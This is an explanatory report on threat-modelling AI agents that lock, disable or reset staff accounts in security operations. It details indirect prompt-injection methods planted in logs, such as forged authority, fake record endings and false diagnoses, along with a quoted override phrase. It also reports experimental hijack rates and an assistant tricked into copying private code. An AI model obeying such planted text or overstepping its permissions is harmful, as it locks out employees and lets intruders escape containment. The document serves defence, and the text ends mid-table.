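# Security of AI agents with privileged identity access: threat modelling for defensive deployments

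## Privileged identity work and the agents that do it

In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out steps through software tools with limited human direction. An agent with privileged identity access can change other people's accounts. Security teams want such agents for defence because, when an attacker takes over an employee's account, an agent can sign the attacker out, lock the account or replace its password faster than a person could. Analysts have long done this work by hand, and the risks of giving it to an agent depend on how accounts and permissions work.

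### Accounts, tokens and privilege

An identity is the record a computer system uses to tell one person, device or program from another. Authentication checks that whoever is signing in matches that identity, usually with a password plus a second factor such as a prompt on a phone. Authorisation determines what the identity may then do, such as read a mailbox or edit a payroll file. Most companies keep their identities, groups and permissions in a central database called a directory, such as Microsoft's Entra ID.

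After a user signs in, the directory issues an access token, a signed piece of data that the user's browser or app presents to each service in place of the password. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so attackers steal tokens as well as passwords. Changing the password may not remove an intruder who has already signed in.

A privileged identity is an account that can change other accounts, permissions or security settings. It may belong to a person or a program. A program signs in to a directory such as Entra ID under an identity called a service principal. The level of privilege ranges from modest, such as a help-desk worker's ability to reset passwords, to nearly total, such as an administrator's ability to appoint other administrators.

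Larger organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that looks for attacks and responds to them. The team works from telemetry, which is the logs, alerts, metrics and traces that record what systems and users did. A central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects telemetry from laptops, servers, cloud services and the directory, compares events across these sources, and raises an alert when a pattern resembles an attack. Analysts work through the alerts in a queue.

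### One compromised account, handled by hand

A hypothetical distribution company has 5,000 staff. At 02:10 its central log system raises an alert on an accounting clerk's user account. For an hour, someone at one internet address has been trying a few common passwords against several hundred staff accounts, a technique known as password spraying. The clerk used one of those passwords and, half asleep, approved the sign-in prompt on his phone.

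The analyst on duty first has to establish whether the alert is real. She checks the clerk's sign-in history for earlier use of that country or device, rules out a business trip, and reads the audit log to see what the account did next. The account created a mailbox rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address, which points to payment fraud. In *Security Copilot in Defender*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, cristinadagamah (2026) describes much of this stage as still manual, with analysts gathering context, reconstructing timelines and making decisions under time pressure.

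To contain the attack, she revokes the account's sessions, which cancels the longer-lived credentials that apps use to fetch new tokens. Tokens already issued can keep working until they expire, unless the service checks for revocation. She also disables the account to block new sign-ins. Then she resets the password and the second factor, because the attacker may have registered his own phone.

The last step is to restore the account. The analyst deletes the forwarding rule and calls the clerk on a number from the personnel records, since the attacker could have edited the one in the account's profile. Once she has confirmed his identity, she gives him the new credentials and re-enables the account. The clerk cannot work until then, even if the alert was false.

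### Where the agent takes over

A language model produces only text and cannot open a log or lock an account, so developers wrap it in a program and give it the name, purpose and required inputs of each tool it can request. For the clerk's alert, the program sends the model its standing instructions, the alert and the list of tools. The model returns a structured request, for example to search the clerk's sign-in history for the past thirty days. The program makes that call to the directory under its own service principal, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model returns a conclusion or the program reaches a limit on rounds or time.

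Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this loop, the agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times within one task. The standards they are considering for a demonstration project include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which agents find and use outside tools. MCP relies on OAuth, an established standard for issuing and protecting access tokens.

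Searching logs and rebuilding a timeline are the easiest parts of the analyst's work to hand over to an agent. Revoking a session or disabling an account is technically another tool call, and the agent loop runs tools that make changes the same way it runs tools that only read data, unless the developers build in a difference.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads as data, so that the model acts on them. An attacker can do this from outside. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of getting an order to ignore previous instructions into the record of a failed login.

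The damage a wrong output can do depends on the degree of deployment. An agent that summarises describes the clerk's overnight activity to the analyst and leaves the decisions to her. A wrong summary can mislead her, but she can check it against the logs. An agent that recommends also proposes a step, such as disabling the account, but nothing changes until a person agrees. An agent that acts disables the account and reports afterwards. Booth and colleagues also distinguish between taking and recommending actions when they list security agents as a possible use case. The same product can have different degrees of deployment for different actions. For example, a company might let it disable a clerk's account without approval but only recommend disabling the finance director's.

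Automated response is older than language models. A scripted playbook is a sequence of steps written in advance. For example, if the directory rates a sign-in as high risk and the user is not an administrator, the playbook revokes the user's sessions and opens a ticket. A reviewer can read the script and know what it will do, but it works poorly in cases its writers did not foresee. The term can confuse buyers because Microsoft now also uses "playbook" for the coordinated routines that its agents follow.

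An ordinary service account is only an identity, and the program that uses it typically makes the same few calls every night. An agent also needs such an identity, but nobody can list in advance all the calls it will make. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions that does the job, for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

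### The account-response agent

Suppose the distribution company now gives the night's work to an account-response agent. The company uses Entra ID and has 5,000 staff accounts, 15 of which belong to administrators. Its SOC has six analysts, one of whom is on call at night. The agent starts whenever the central log system raises an alert about a sign-in, and it uses its own service principal.

It may read:

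- sign-in alerts, and the sign-in and audit logs behind them
- directory records, including each user's department, manager, groups, roles, devices and registered second factors
- mailbox forwarding rules, but not messages
- incident tickets, including whatever employees have typed into them.

It may change things in four ways:

- revoke the sessions of any staff account
- disable any staff account that does not belong to an administrator
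- reset the password and second factor of any such account
- request temporary administrator rights, which the directory withdraws after a short time (just-in-time access) and which the agent needs before it can disable or reset an administrator's account.

The company has deployed the agent to make the first three kinds of change at any hour, without waiting for a person. The developers gave it no tool for re-enabling or creating accounts, assigning roles, editing sign-in policies or deleting logs, so the analysts handle restoration. The list above doesn't show whether the permissions behind the tools are as narrow as the tools themselves.

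### What vendors sell in late 2026

Microsoft's agents mostly recommend actions on people's accounts rather than take them. Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of Perception, its platform of coordinated security agents, on 17 November. The platform's Triage Agent sorts alerts and gives a verdict with reasons. Its Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs an attack across devices, email and identities and recommends a response, such as containing an account. Customers can set triggers that start both agents before an analyst has opened the alert. The Triage Agent's support for identity alerts was introduced as a preview feature. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation lists alerts for password spraying, suspicious inbox rules and accounts compromised after a spray, which closely resemble the clerk's case.

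"Unattended" here means that the investigation runs without a person. Security teams still decide which actions need approval and must approve the high-impact ones, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, and Microsoft describes the arrangement in similar terms on its product page. The protection therefore depends on the customer's settings. If a company does not class disabling one clerk's account as high impact, the agent could disable it without approval.

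The Identity Risk Management Agent, a preview product within Entra, comes closer to the running example. It examines users the directory has marked as at risk, summarises the evidence and suggests a remedy. According to Microsoft's instructions as of June 2026, the product did not support automatic remediation, so an administrator had to approve every suggestion. A run covers up to 100 users, can take 10 to 15 minutes, and cannot be stopped or paused once it has begun. Being unable to stop a run matters little while the agent only reads and suggests, but it would matter a great deal if the agent could disable accounts.

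A newer preview, the Identity Risk Reduction Agent, works on sign-in policies. After administrators approve its recommendations, Perception creates the new policies in report-only mode, which lets administrators judge a policy's effect before they enforce it (Microsoft, 2026).

Some of the Entra agents can nevertheless make changes. According to Microsoft's June catalogue, the Conditional Access Optimization Agent can create new report-only policies but needs approval to change policies. For the Application Lifecycle Management Agent, the catalogue lists only read access under "Permissions", but the description of the agent's identity a few lines higher includes access for creating and disabling applications. Anyone assessing such a product has to consider everything its identity can do, including actions that normally require a person's approval.

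Other vendors go further. Blackpoint Cyber has made generally available an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). It is the closest of the products described here to the account-response agent, though a launch report is not evidence of how often the agent contains the right account. SailPoint, an identity-management company, offers remedies for dormant accounts and hidden administrators that range from one-click fixes, such as revoking access or disabling an identity, to "fully automated policy enforcement", according to Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026). That phrase could equally describe fixed rules or a model's choices, and a buyer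 would need to ask which.

Microsoft lets AI act alone elsewhere. Vulnerability shielding, a preview feature described in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), is on by default and autonomously applies temporary controls to vulnerable systems, rather than accounts, during an active attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* reports that the company has also announced Guardian Agents, which monitor other agents and adjust their permissions as risk changes. In a company that bought Guardian Agents, the account-response agent's own permissions would also be under automated control.

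### Why defenders want them

Koutidis and colleagues make the usual case for automation, which is that analysts face too many alerts, most of them false or of little value, and that there are too few analysts, with turnover among junior staff further reducing expertise. They cite field studies but don't quantify the shortage. Microsoft's figures instead measure how much work its agents can take on. Microsoft estimates that its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, and has claimed that an earlier agent for phishing reports triages thousands of alerts a day, typically within 15 minutes of detection. Neither figure shows how many of the agents' verdicts were correct.

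The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports from its own investigations that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other systems, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began removing data within four minutes. In its Perception announcement, Microsoft compares a phishing campaign that took roughly fourteen days a year ago with comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Both companies sell defences against such attacks, and two campaigns are too few to establish a trend. Even if these figures are well off, an analyst woken at night would still respond too late to many attacks.

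If identity alerts took as long to triage as Microsoft's phishing reports, a person would not see the recommendation for a quarter of an hour, about half of CrowdStrike's average. Against the fastest intrusions, a recommendation that waits for approval is of little use. This is a reason to let an agent act without approval, especially to revoke sessions and disable accounts, because those steps interrupt the attacker and an analyst can restore the user's access the next morning. The case for automatic credential resets is weaker, since they can usually wait for a person once the account is disabled. Administrators' accounts are harder to protect this way because attackers want them most and the account-response agent cannot disable them without administrator rights of its own.

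## How to build the threat model

A threat model sets out what an organisation must protect, from whom, the paths by which harm can arrive, and what blocks each path. The distribution company can build one for its account-response agent in seven steps. It lists the assets, draws the components and the trust boundaries between them, names the form of data that crosses each boundary, lists the adversaries and failures, traces the paths to harm, ranks those paths, and assigns a control to each. The directory's administrators need to take part along with the agent's developers, because the directory determines what the agent's service principal may do.

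### Assets and trust boundaries

The obvious assets are the staff accounts, especially those of administrators. Others exist only because of the agent: the credential its service principal uses to sign in, its standing instructions, its tool definitions, and the settings that determine which actions need approval. The logs also need protection, because they contain personal data and analysts need them intact to find out what the agent did.

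Containment is also an asset. An attacker who gets the agent to close a true alert does no direct harm to any account, but the intruder remains in the system. A list of only harmful actions would omit this attack.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In their design for an alert-reading response system, Koutidis and colleagues place boundaries between the monitored computers, the central log system, a filtering proxy, the model's provider and the program that executes responses. They label each crossing with the data's format, which limits what an attacker can send. An attacker can write anything in a free-text field, including instructions to the model, but can only supply a wrong address in a field that accepts nothing but internet addresses.

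For the account-response agent, the crossings look like this:

| Crossing | Form of the data | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in page to directory logs | User name and browser description as the visitor sent them; time and internet address as the directory recorded them | Anyone on the internet |
| Employee to incident ticket | Free text | Any employee, or anyone using an employee's account |
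| Log system, directory and tickets to the agent's program | Structured records, some with free text in their fields | Visitors and employees |
| Program to model | One block of text with instructions, alert, tool descriptions and earlier results | Visitors, employees, engineers and tool suppliers |
| Model to program | A structured request with a tool name and an account name | The model's provider, and anyone who influenced the text |
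| Program to directory | A call with an access token | The program, or anyone who holds its credential |
| Engineers to program | Instructions, settings and approval rules | Engineers, or anyone using their accounts |

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that trusted instructions and untrusted outside data share the model's context window, the text it works from, with no clear line between them. The company therefore can't rely on the model to keep the developers' instructions apart from a stranger's user name. It has to assume that the least trusted contributor to the text may have shaped any request the model makes, and check each request in ordinary code before it reaches the directory. Koutidis and colleagues treat the model's provider as "semi-trusted" for similar reasons. In their design, the provider must not see unredacted personal or infrastructure data, and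 no program may execute the model's output verbatim.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists memory among the components of an agent. If the developers later let the account-response agent keep notes between alerts, the drawing needs another crossing, because text that an attacker plants on Monday could affect how the agent handles an alert on Friday.

### Five sources of harm

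An outsider can write into telemetry, for example through a failed sign-in. In Koutidis and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls at least one log source and may try to make the model follow instructions in a log line, make it recommend action against a harmless target, or extract sensitive log content through its reply. They assume that the log system, the model and the operator's workstation are uncompromised. Those assumptions are reasonable for a study of planted text, but a company that copied this threat model would miss most of the other sources of harm. They also did not test identity logs, the account-response agent's main input.

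A malicious or careless operator can do harm through the agent's settings. An engineer could edit the standing instructions so that the agent always closes alerts on one account, or could switch off an approval step during a test and forget to restore it. An outsider with an engineer's stolen session might make the same changes from the agent's control panel. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes changes to an agent's configuration in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and notes that a change affects every agent that shares the configuration.

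According to MITRE, an attacker who compromises a supplier or tool can cause harm in three ways: by putting instructions in the tool description that the model reads, by altering the tool's code, or by making the tool return misleading results. An attack through altered code works even if the model behaves correctly. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message but silently adds a hidden recipient. For an agent with privileged identity access, the equivalent would be a password-reset tool that works normally but sends a copy of each new password to an outsider. MITRE treats poisoned data, where an uncompromised tool retrieves malicious text, as a separate threat. Reviewing a tool's code may reveal a hidden recipient, but it will not remove malicious instructions from a ticket that the tool retrieves.

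An attacker who steals the agent's credential can sign in as the service principal and call the directory directly, without going through the model. This bypasses the model's instructions, the filters, the limits in the tools and any approval step in the agent's program. MITRE observes that developers often leave such credentials in configuration files for convenience, although safer storage exists.

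The agent can also make errors when nobody is attacking it. It might mistake an employee's business trip for an intrusion, or disable the wrong account when two employees have similar names. In a live exercise, Koutidis and colleagues saw their model choose targets imprecisely and drift from the intended action.

One incident can combine several of these sources, but the company should list them separately because they call for different controls. For example, filtering incoming text does not stop an attacker from using a stolen credential.

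### Reachable authority

To judge how much harm a thief could do, the company needs to know the agent's reachable authority. This includes everything an administrator granted the agent's identity directly, plus everything that identity can gain control of by using its permissions in sequence.

The directory can be drawn as a graph in which every account, group and role is a node. An arrow runs from X to Y if control of X is enough to take control of Y. The reachable authority of X is then the set of nodes at the end of some chain of arrows that starts at X:

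R(X) = { Y : there is a chain X → … → Y }

Direct grants are the nodes one arrow away from X. A short program can find the rest of the nodes X can reach. It starts with X, adds every node that an arrow from the current set leads to, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

Suppose the engineers are in a hurry and give the agent's service principal the right to reset any password and second factor in the company. They rely on the code of the reset tool to refuse administrators' accounts. The agent holds no administrator role, but the graph contains this path:

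agent's service principal → an administrator's account → full control of the directory

A thief with the agent's credential first sets a new password and second factor for one of the 15 administrators. He then signs in as that administrator, who can appoint other administrators and change any policy. The agent's reachable authority therefore covers the whole directory.

The refusal in the tool's code doesn't stop a credential thief, because he never uses the tool. It does stop an outsider who has only planted text in a log, since a misled model can act only through its tools. Even without the refusal, the outsider would gain less than the thief, because he would still have to learn the new password. If the tool generates the password and shows it only to an analyst, the outsider can lock an administrator out but can't take over the account. The company should draw the graph for credential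 theft because it is the worse case.

The remedy is to exclude the administrators' accounts in the directory itself. Directories such as Entra ID let a company grant the right to reset ordinary users' credentials without the right to reset administrators'. With the narrower right, the agent has arrows to 4,985 staff accounts instead of 5,000, and the two-step path no longer exists.

The thief may still have other paths to full control. Suppose a help-desk supervisor, who is not one of the 15, manages the membership of a group whose members receive an administrator role. An exclusion list based on job titles would omit her. The thief could gain full control by resetting her credentials, signing in as her, and adding an account he controls to the group.

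The safer rule is to remove the agent's arrow to every node from which full control is reachable. This cuts every path in the graph from the agent to full control, because the first arrow of any such path leads to one of those nodes.

The account-response agent can also request temporary administrator rights, so the diagram needs an arrow for that request too. If the directory grants the request automatically, a thief can use the rights to reset an administrator's credentials and take full control, despite the exclusion. He keeps the administrator's account even after the agent's temporary rights expire. Someone other than the agent therefore has to approve the request.

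The graph shows only the arrows that the company knows about. If an administrator uses the same password on two accounts, for example, the graph won't include an arrow between them. It also goes out of date whenever somebody changes a group or grants a role, so the company needs to recompute it regularly.

### Ranking the paths and choosing controls

The analysts trace each path from a source of harm, through each crossing, to an asset. In a planted-text path, for example, a visitor types instructions into the user-name field, the directory logs them, and the log system raises an alert. The program passes the record to the model, the model outputs a request to disable an account, and the program carries it out. At each crossing, the analysts note what would block the path. A rule in ordinary code that always refuses a certain request blocks every path that depends on that request. A filter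 that catches most planted text makes the path harder to use, but the path stays on the list.

They then judge each path by how bad the result would be, how easily it could happen, and how far they could reverse it. The ratings below are illustrative judgements about an invented company.

| Path to harm | Consequence | Ease | Reversibility | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants text in a failed sign-in, and the agent disables several finance accounts | Medium | Medium | Good: analysts re-enable the accounts | Hourly cap on disabled accounts |
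| An outsider plants text, and the agent closes a true alert | High | Medium | Poor: money or data may be gone | Fixed rule that sends high-risk alerts to an analyst regardless of the agent's verdict |
| An engineer turns on automatic approval for administrator rights, and an intruder uses them | Very high | Medium | Poor | Second person approves changes to settings |
| A supplier's reset tool copies new passwords to an outsider | High | Low | Fair: another reset locks him out, but he may already have used the accounts | Review of each tool version before use |
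| A thief uses the agent's credential to take over an administrator's account | Very high | Low | Poor | Exclusion in the directory of every account that leads to full control |
| The agent mistakes one employee's business trip for an intrusion | Low | High | Good | Second piece of evidence before the agent disables an account |
| A faulty alert rule leads the agent to reset 500 accounts | High | Low | Slow | Hourly cap on resets |

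Reversibility needs its own column because it depends on both the action and its scale. If a mistaken credential reset takes a ten-minute phone call to fix, one is a nuisance, but five hundred would take about 83 hours of work, or nearly 14 hours with all six analysts on the phone. The affected staff would be locked out while they waited.

Converting the ratings to numbers and multiplying them could give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster. It is better to start with the paths that could do severe harm and leave little chance of recovery, even if they are difficult for an attacker. For this company, those are the theft of the agent's credential and the automatic approval of administrator rights. The planted text that closes a true alert comes next. The mistaken business trip can be addressed later, even though it will probably happen most often.

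The threat model should record the drawbacks of each control. For example, a cap of 20 disabled accounts per hour limits the damage from planted text or a faulty rule. But in a real attack on 200 accounts, the agent could disable only 20 of them in the first hour.

### What the published catalogues add

A company that relies only on its own ideas will overlook some attack paths, and several published lists can help fill the gaps. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. It names six kinds of threat to consider at each component and trust boundary crossing: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most apply directly to agents. A thief who uses the agent's credential is spoofing the agent, an edit to its instructions is tampering, and a wave of disabled accounts is denial of service.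 Repudiation, which means that someone can deny having done something, is a useful prompt because the directory's log will record that the service principal disabled an account but not which alert or instruction led to it.

STRIDE is weaker at identifying attacks that use planted text. When an outsider misleads the agent this way, the agent's identity is genuine, nobody has altered its messages in transit, and it has permission for the call. An experienced analyst could file the case under elevation of privilege, since the outsider obtains an action he has no right to, but none of the six headings directs the analyst to check log entries for planted text. The agent's own mistakes fit no heading well, because STRIDE lists threats from attackers.

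ATLAS is more specific about planted text. The July 2026 edition groups techniques under 16 attacker aims, such as gaining access or stealing credentials, and labels each technique feasible, demonstrated or realized, in rising order of evidence. MITRE rates poisoned tools as realized, theft of credentials from an agent's configuration as demonstrated, and poisoned data in the sources used by an agent's tools as only feasible. The labels are a starting point for the ease column, but they don't show how hard an attack would be at a particular company.

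In ATLAS, MITRE recommends restricting tool use once untrusted data enters the model's context, for example by requiring a person's confirmation. The account-response agent reads untrusted data on every run, so applying this strictly would require confirmation for every action, and the agent would lose the speed that justified deploying it. MITRE lets the restriction vary with the consequences of the action, so the company could let the agent revoke sessions on its own but require approval for any action that affects an administrator.

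ATLAS omits the agent's own errors because MITRE writes its techniques as things an adversary may do. Much of what a thief would do after stealing the credential is also ordinary intrusion, which MITRE covers in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October release of ATT&CK includes AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for company networks, so the two catalogues are less distinct than they were. MITRE (2026) has also begun to produce attack scenarios that defenders can run. The first ones include prompt injection against company chatbots. A company would need to write more for an agent that can lock people out of their accounts.

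*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers some threats that ATLAS does not. Its ten entries include cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated steps, and agents that act outside their instructions. Another entry is confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. This entry applies directly to the request for administrator rights, because the analyst who has to approve it at 02:10 may have little information except the agent's own account of why it needs the rights.

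The most relevant entry in the OWASP list is identity and privilege abuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking credentials or access that they have inherited. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a named incident for six of the ten entries, but not for this one. The entry is a reason to examine the agent's permissions, but none of these lists can show what authority the agent could reach. That depends on details in the company's own directory, such as whether a particular help-desk supervisor controls a particular group.

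Companies that must show compliance may prefer to start from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which NIST plans to adapt for agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines such an adaptation, called a control overlay, as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a general baseline. An overlay for agents would help with assigning controls, the last step of the method.

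NIST has not yet published its control overlays for AI agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), the project page renamed in October 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses but offers only an outline for predictive AI. That outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), places the volume on agents last in the release order, and NIST expects to complete the series in 2027.

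### Is the agent just another insider?

A company can't assume that its existing insider programme will replace much of the work above. That programme has controls for employees who misuse their access, and treating an agent as simply another insider depends on several premises, not all of which hold.

The agent's access is legitimate because the company gave the service principal its permissions, so a firewall that keeps strangers out will not stop it. The usual measures against excessive access therefore apply: granting only the access the job needs, logging its use, and removing it when the job ends.

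The insider comparison also assumes an actor whose loyalties are fairly stable. An analyst who finds an order to "ignore previous instructions" in the record of a failed sign-in will recognise it as an attack, but the agent may follow it and then handle the next alert correctly. Background checks and the threat of dismissal work on people because people have careers and reputations to lose. These controls have no obvious counterpart for a model, which may also change overnight when its provider updates it.

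An agent can also act faster than a human insider. An insider who disables accounts by hand has to work through them one by one, and a colleague may notice before he has done many. An agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone looks at a screen, so monitoring tuned to the speed of human misuse may raise the alarm too late.

Many insider-threat programmes require two people to approve a sensitive action, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or to be corrupt at the same time. A second copy of the same model gives much weaker protection, because both copies may well fail together if they read the same planted text. The second approval has to come from a person, or from a check that doesn't read that text.

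An agent is in some ways easier to secure than a human administrator. The company can record everything the agent reads and every call it makes, which few employees would accept. It can also limit the agent to four kinds of change, while a human administrator usually needs much broader access. But unusual behaviour may be hard to detect, because detection programs need a picture of normal behaviour and, as Booth and colleagues observe, an agent's required actions may be hard to predict.

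*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the program around it to the operating system's kernel, which decides which requests to carry out. This comparison puts the controls outside the model. According to the paper, security guidance in an agent's instructions only influences what the model writes, and later text can override it.

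Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which they processed input. These extensible agents run in users' own environments, and a managed security product may separate data and privileges better. A buyer can ask the vendor where the product enforces its limits.

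For the account-response agent, the operating-system comparison is better for deciding where to put controls, and the insider comparison is still useful for deciding how much access to grant. Neither prevents errors of judgement by the model. The program can block every request to disable an administrator's account, but if the model wrongly identifies an intruder in the clerk's account and requests that it be disabled, the program will do so because the rules allow it.

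## Attacks through the logs and alerts the agent reads

An attacker can cause such an error of judgement on purpose by writing into the logs that the agent reads. This is indirect prompt injection, and telemetry suits it better than most text does because the defender's own systems record what the attacker sends. Attacking those systems is therefore enough to reach an agent that reads security logs, whereas a message to an agent that reads email has to get past the mail filters first.

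### How attackers write the evidence

The directory keeps user names and browser descriptions as visitors sent them because investigators need both, and web servers do the same with requested addresses. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both an intrusion attempt and text meant to hide it. A developer can assume that most ordinary documents an agent reads are honest, but that assumption is less safe for the records behind a security alert, which reached the agent because something about them looked hostile.

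The attacker can also influence when the agent reads the planted text. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack that exploits the way programs log errors. A program usually records a failed operation with the input that caused it, and a burst of failures raises the alert that starts the agent. The attack tool maps the pages and forms of a public website, then sends malformed requests with the planted text in every field it can safely change. It needs no password and no knowledge of the agent. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 records. Against the account-response agent, password spraying could both raise the alert, through the failed sign-ins, and plant the text, through their user-name fields.

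Decoys make the exposure worse. Some defenders plant fake files or storage areas to detect anyone who touches them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a decoy that accepts writes lets an intruder write anything in it, expecting a defender to read it.

Attackers already use prompt injection against security tools. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, responded in March to intrusions by a group whose techniques included prompt injection against scanners built on language models. Scanners differ from agents that read sign-in logs, but the case suggests MITRE's rating of poisoned data as only feasible may be out of date. The evidence on how often such attacks succeed comes from experiments.

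### Commands, forged authority and false diagnoses

The wording of the planted text matters a great deal. A crude command tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the event harmless. A forged claim of authority looks like a note from a senior analyst who has already cleared the entry. Some attackers instead forge the layout, adding a fake end-of-record mark followed by an invented verdict. A false diagnosis offers a believable cause for what the agent sees, and often a remedy, without giving an order or claiming authority. In the clerk's case, the attacker might blame the failed sign-ins on a mail app that kept trying an old password.

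Pandey and Bhujang tested commands and forgeries on GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model. The model had to label each log event, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence gave 48 test conditions. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial log records, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious record.

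Crude commands never got a malicious record labelled as benign, and commands disguised as encoded text failed at every task. Forged authority worked on 82 of the 120 malicious records (68%) when the model had no defence. The forged layout changed only 17% of labels but corrupted 96% of summaries. In those summaries, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than calling the event benign outright. A monitor that looks only for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

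| Defence | Forged authority: wrong labels | Forged layout: corrupted summaries | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include the two kinds of planted text that mostly failed anyway, and a real attacker would choose a kind that works. Forged authority also succeeded more often with a fixed set of outputs than with marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that forcing the model to choose leads it to label more of the doubtful cases benign, though they did not test that explanation. A fixed set of outputs keeps the model from inventing an answer, but the model can still pick the wrong one, just as an agent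 limited to a fixed list of actions can still pick the wrong action.

Recommendations were harder to corrupt than summaries. With no defence, forged authority and forged layout each led the model to recommend no action on a real attack in 34% to 39% of cases.

These figures describe one model reading artificial logs, with a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points on the main rates. The model had no tools, and the attacker could not revise his text after seeing a result. The experiment still shows why a company has to test the model it will use. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that crude commands would succeed 92% of the time when the analyst labelled undefended records, but none succeeded against the real model.

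Claims of authority still appear to work on newer systems. Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and the assistant copied private code to an account the testers controlled. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that researchers at Cisco Talos examined real hostile prompts to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and found that a plain statement of permission was usually enough. However, those prompts came from the tools' users, whom a model is supposed to obey. A model may treat a claim in a log field differently, because whoever wrote it has no authority to instruct the model.

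Pasquini and colleagues tested false diagnoses on agents that repair faults in IT systems. Their planted text gave a cause that matched the errors the attacker had just triggered and a remedy that would weaken the system, such as going back to a software version with known flaws. They combined three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful remedies, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

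The agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. It also varied by application, from 97% for the social network to 82% for a hotel-booking system. There the attacker could write only into web addresses, and their encoding garbled much of his text. A second language model judged whether each remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

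For comparison, the researchers attached the same harmful remedies to ten standard prompt injections and tried them on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, although the agent had accepted these remedies when they came with a plausible explanation. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the injected text as hostile and proposed countermeasures.

Some agents also made the attacker's planted diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the diagnosis. A person reviewing the agent's recommendation would see accurate internal details that no outsider should know.

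Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to also work in security operations centres, but they did not test it there. Their agents could run any command on a server, whereas the account-response agent cannot install or downgrade software. A false diagnosis could still lead it to close a true alert or disable the wrong accounts.

One safeguard is to compare different kinds of telemetry. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a check that flags a case when logs, metrics and traces disagree by more than a set amount, but warns that sources can agree and still be wrong. In the attack on IT agents, for example, the errors were real and only the stated cause was false, so the logs and error counts would both show a failure. To check the claim about the clerk's mail app, the agent needs a source with evidence about the cause that the attacker cannot write to, such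 as the directory's record of the clerk's registered devices.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents with tools to read logs and run commands. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build records. The test program intercepted every command before it could do damage. Shah ran each model on each text five times in each of three conditions, for 160 runs per model per condition. The conditions differed in how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to act.

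The hijack rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the planted action. Shah counted a run as a hijack only if the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The table covers the runs in which the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Hijack rate | Runs with any dangerous command | Runs in which the model flagged an injection |
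|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
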